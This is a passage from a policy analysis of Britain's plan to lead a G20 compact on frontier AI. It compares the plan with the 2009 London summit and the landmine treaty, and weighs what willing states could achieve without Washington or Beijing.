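Britain would also negotiate from a weaker position. The EU can offer other governments its experience of running an AI Office with legal powers, and Illinois will soon be able to show whether compulsory audits work. Britain can offer AISI's considerable expertise, but its negotiators will have to explain why British law lets a company refuse the checks they recommend. Any government that wants to avoid binding rules can point to Britain as an example.

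The two sides disagree most about a comprehensive law, but Parliament could pass a short act instead. It could give AISI a right to test the most powerful models and require their developers to report serious incidents. The second and third guardrails would need such powers under almost any version of the compact. The act could leave thresholds and definitions to regulations, which ministers can change more easily, and let developers reuse reports written for the EU or New York. It would not settle the larger questions the Joint Committee raised about discrimination and individual rights, which Parliament could deal with separately.

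### The comparison with 2009

Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did for financial regulation, according to Enikos. Brown was prime minister when Britain last chaired the G20. He hosted its leaders in London on 2 April 2009, less than seven months after the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The leaders promised $1.1 trillion in support for the world economy and created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators and reviews their work but has no legal power over them.

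The history of the London communiqué supports part of Burnham's plan. Governments agreed on principles first, and although the communiqué was not a treaty, they then based national laws and new rules on how much capital banks must hold on it. But the process was slow. Regulators did not agree on the last large package of capital rules until 2017, and in 2025 Britain postponed most of it until January 2027.

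The comparison is weaker on what each government had to offer. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board published its first list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy. It named 29 banks in 12 countries, including eight American, four British and one Chinese. A government that imposed stricter rules on its own banks got some protection in return, because others did the same to banks that could have hurt it. Very few countries have a company that trains frontier models, so most of the G20 would be asking the United States and China to restrict their companies, with no similar companies of their own to restrict in exchange.

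Countries without AI companies can still offer customers, sites for data centres and information about attacks. Several G20 members with no bank on the list also accepted the financial rules, because the crisis had hurt them anyway. AI accidents could likewise hurt countries without AI companies, which gives them a reason to want an agreement but not the power to obtain one.

Brown had two further advantages. Bank supervisors already had legal powers in every member country and had worked together in the Basel Committee since the 1970s, so leaders could instruct people who were able to act. Many banks also needed public money to survive, and Brown's government was in a good position to set conditions because it had just bought most of the Royal Bank of Scotland. No government has rescued a frontier developer, and neither Britain nor the American federal government has a regulator with general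 authority over one.

### Starting without Washington or Beijing

The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the compact or reduce it to something like the Carolina Principles. Trump rejected global regulation again in November, and China resists outside access to its companies. If the structural obstacles are as strong as Chatham House thinks, an agreement that either country refuses would leave out many of the companies it was meant to cover. On this view, Britain should accept a weak text that both will sign, because nothing stronger would work without them.

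Other countries have shown some willingness to start anyway. In September, Norway and Finland launched an appeal for international control of AI, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, Teknisk Ukeblad reports. Enikos, in the headline of its summary, calls Burnham's plan a "coalition of the willing". The G20 can sometimes act without its largest member. When the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the leaders who attended adopted a declaration despite American objections.

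The treaty against landmines is a more demanding precedent. Negotiators finished the text in Oslo in 1997, and 122 countries signed it that December, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty made landmines much less acceptable, even among some countries that stayed out. But Finland left in January 2026 because it feared Russia, which had never accepted the ban. A country may likewise abandon limits on AI if it thinks a rival outside the agreement is becoming dangerous.

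The countries that signed the landmine treaty also had mines of their own to give up, while a coalition on AI would have to rely mainly on its markets. If the EU, Britain, Canada and Norway all refused to let companies sell a frontier model until independent experts had tested it, most developers would probably cooperate, because those customers are worth more than the tests cost. Developers would have less reason to cooperate if Britain acted alone. The coalition could also lose access to a model if its developer withheld it or Washington cut off access, as it briefly did in June.

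Some guardrails therefore need the two powers' consent more than others. Willing states could require incident reports and outside tests for any model sold in their countries. They couldn't make an American company keep people in charge of research it does entirely in California, so the guardrail on human control needs the US government's consent more than any other government's. Keeping dangerous models from criminals requires China's consent as well as America's, because Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models.

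Britain would find it politically difficult to lead a group that Washington opposed. It sided with the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement in 2025, and it now wants the defence partnership. A common form for reporting incidents would be a less provocative start, since it would help American companies that already have to report to several authorities. Britain, Norway, Germany and Canada could adopt the form together before the Manchester summit and leave it open to the United States and China. However, developers in Britain would have no legal duty to fill it in until Parliament created one.
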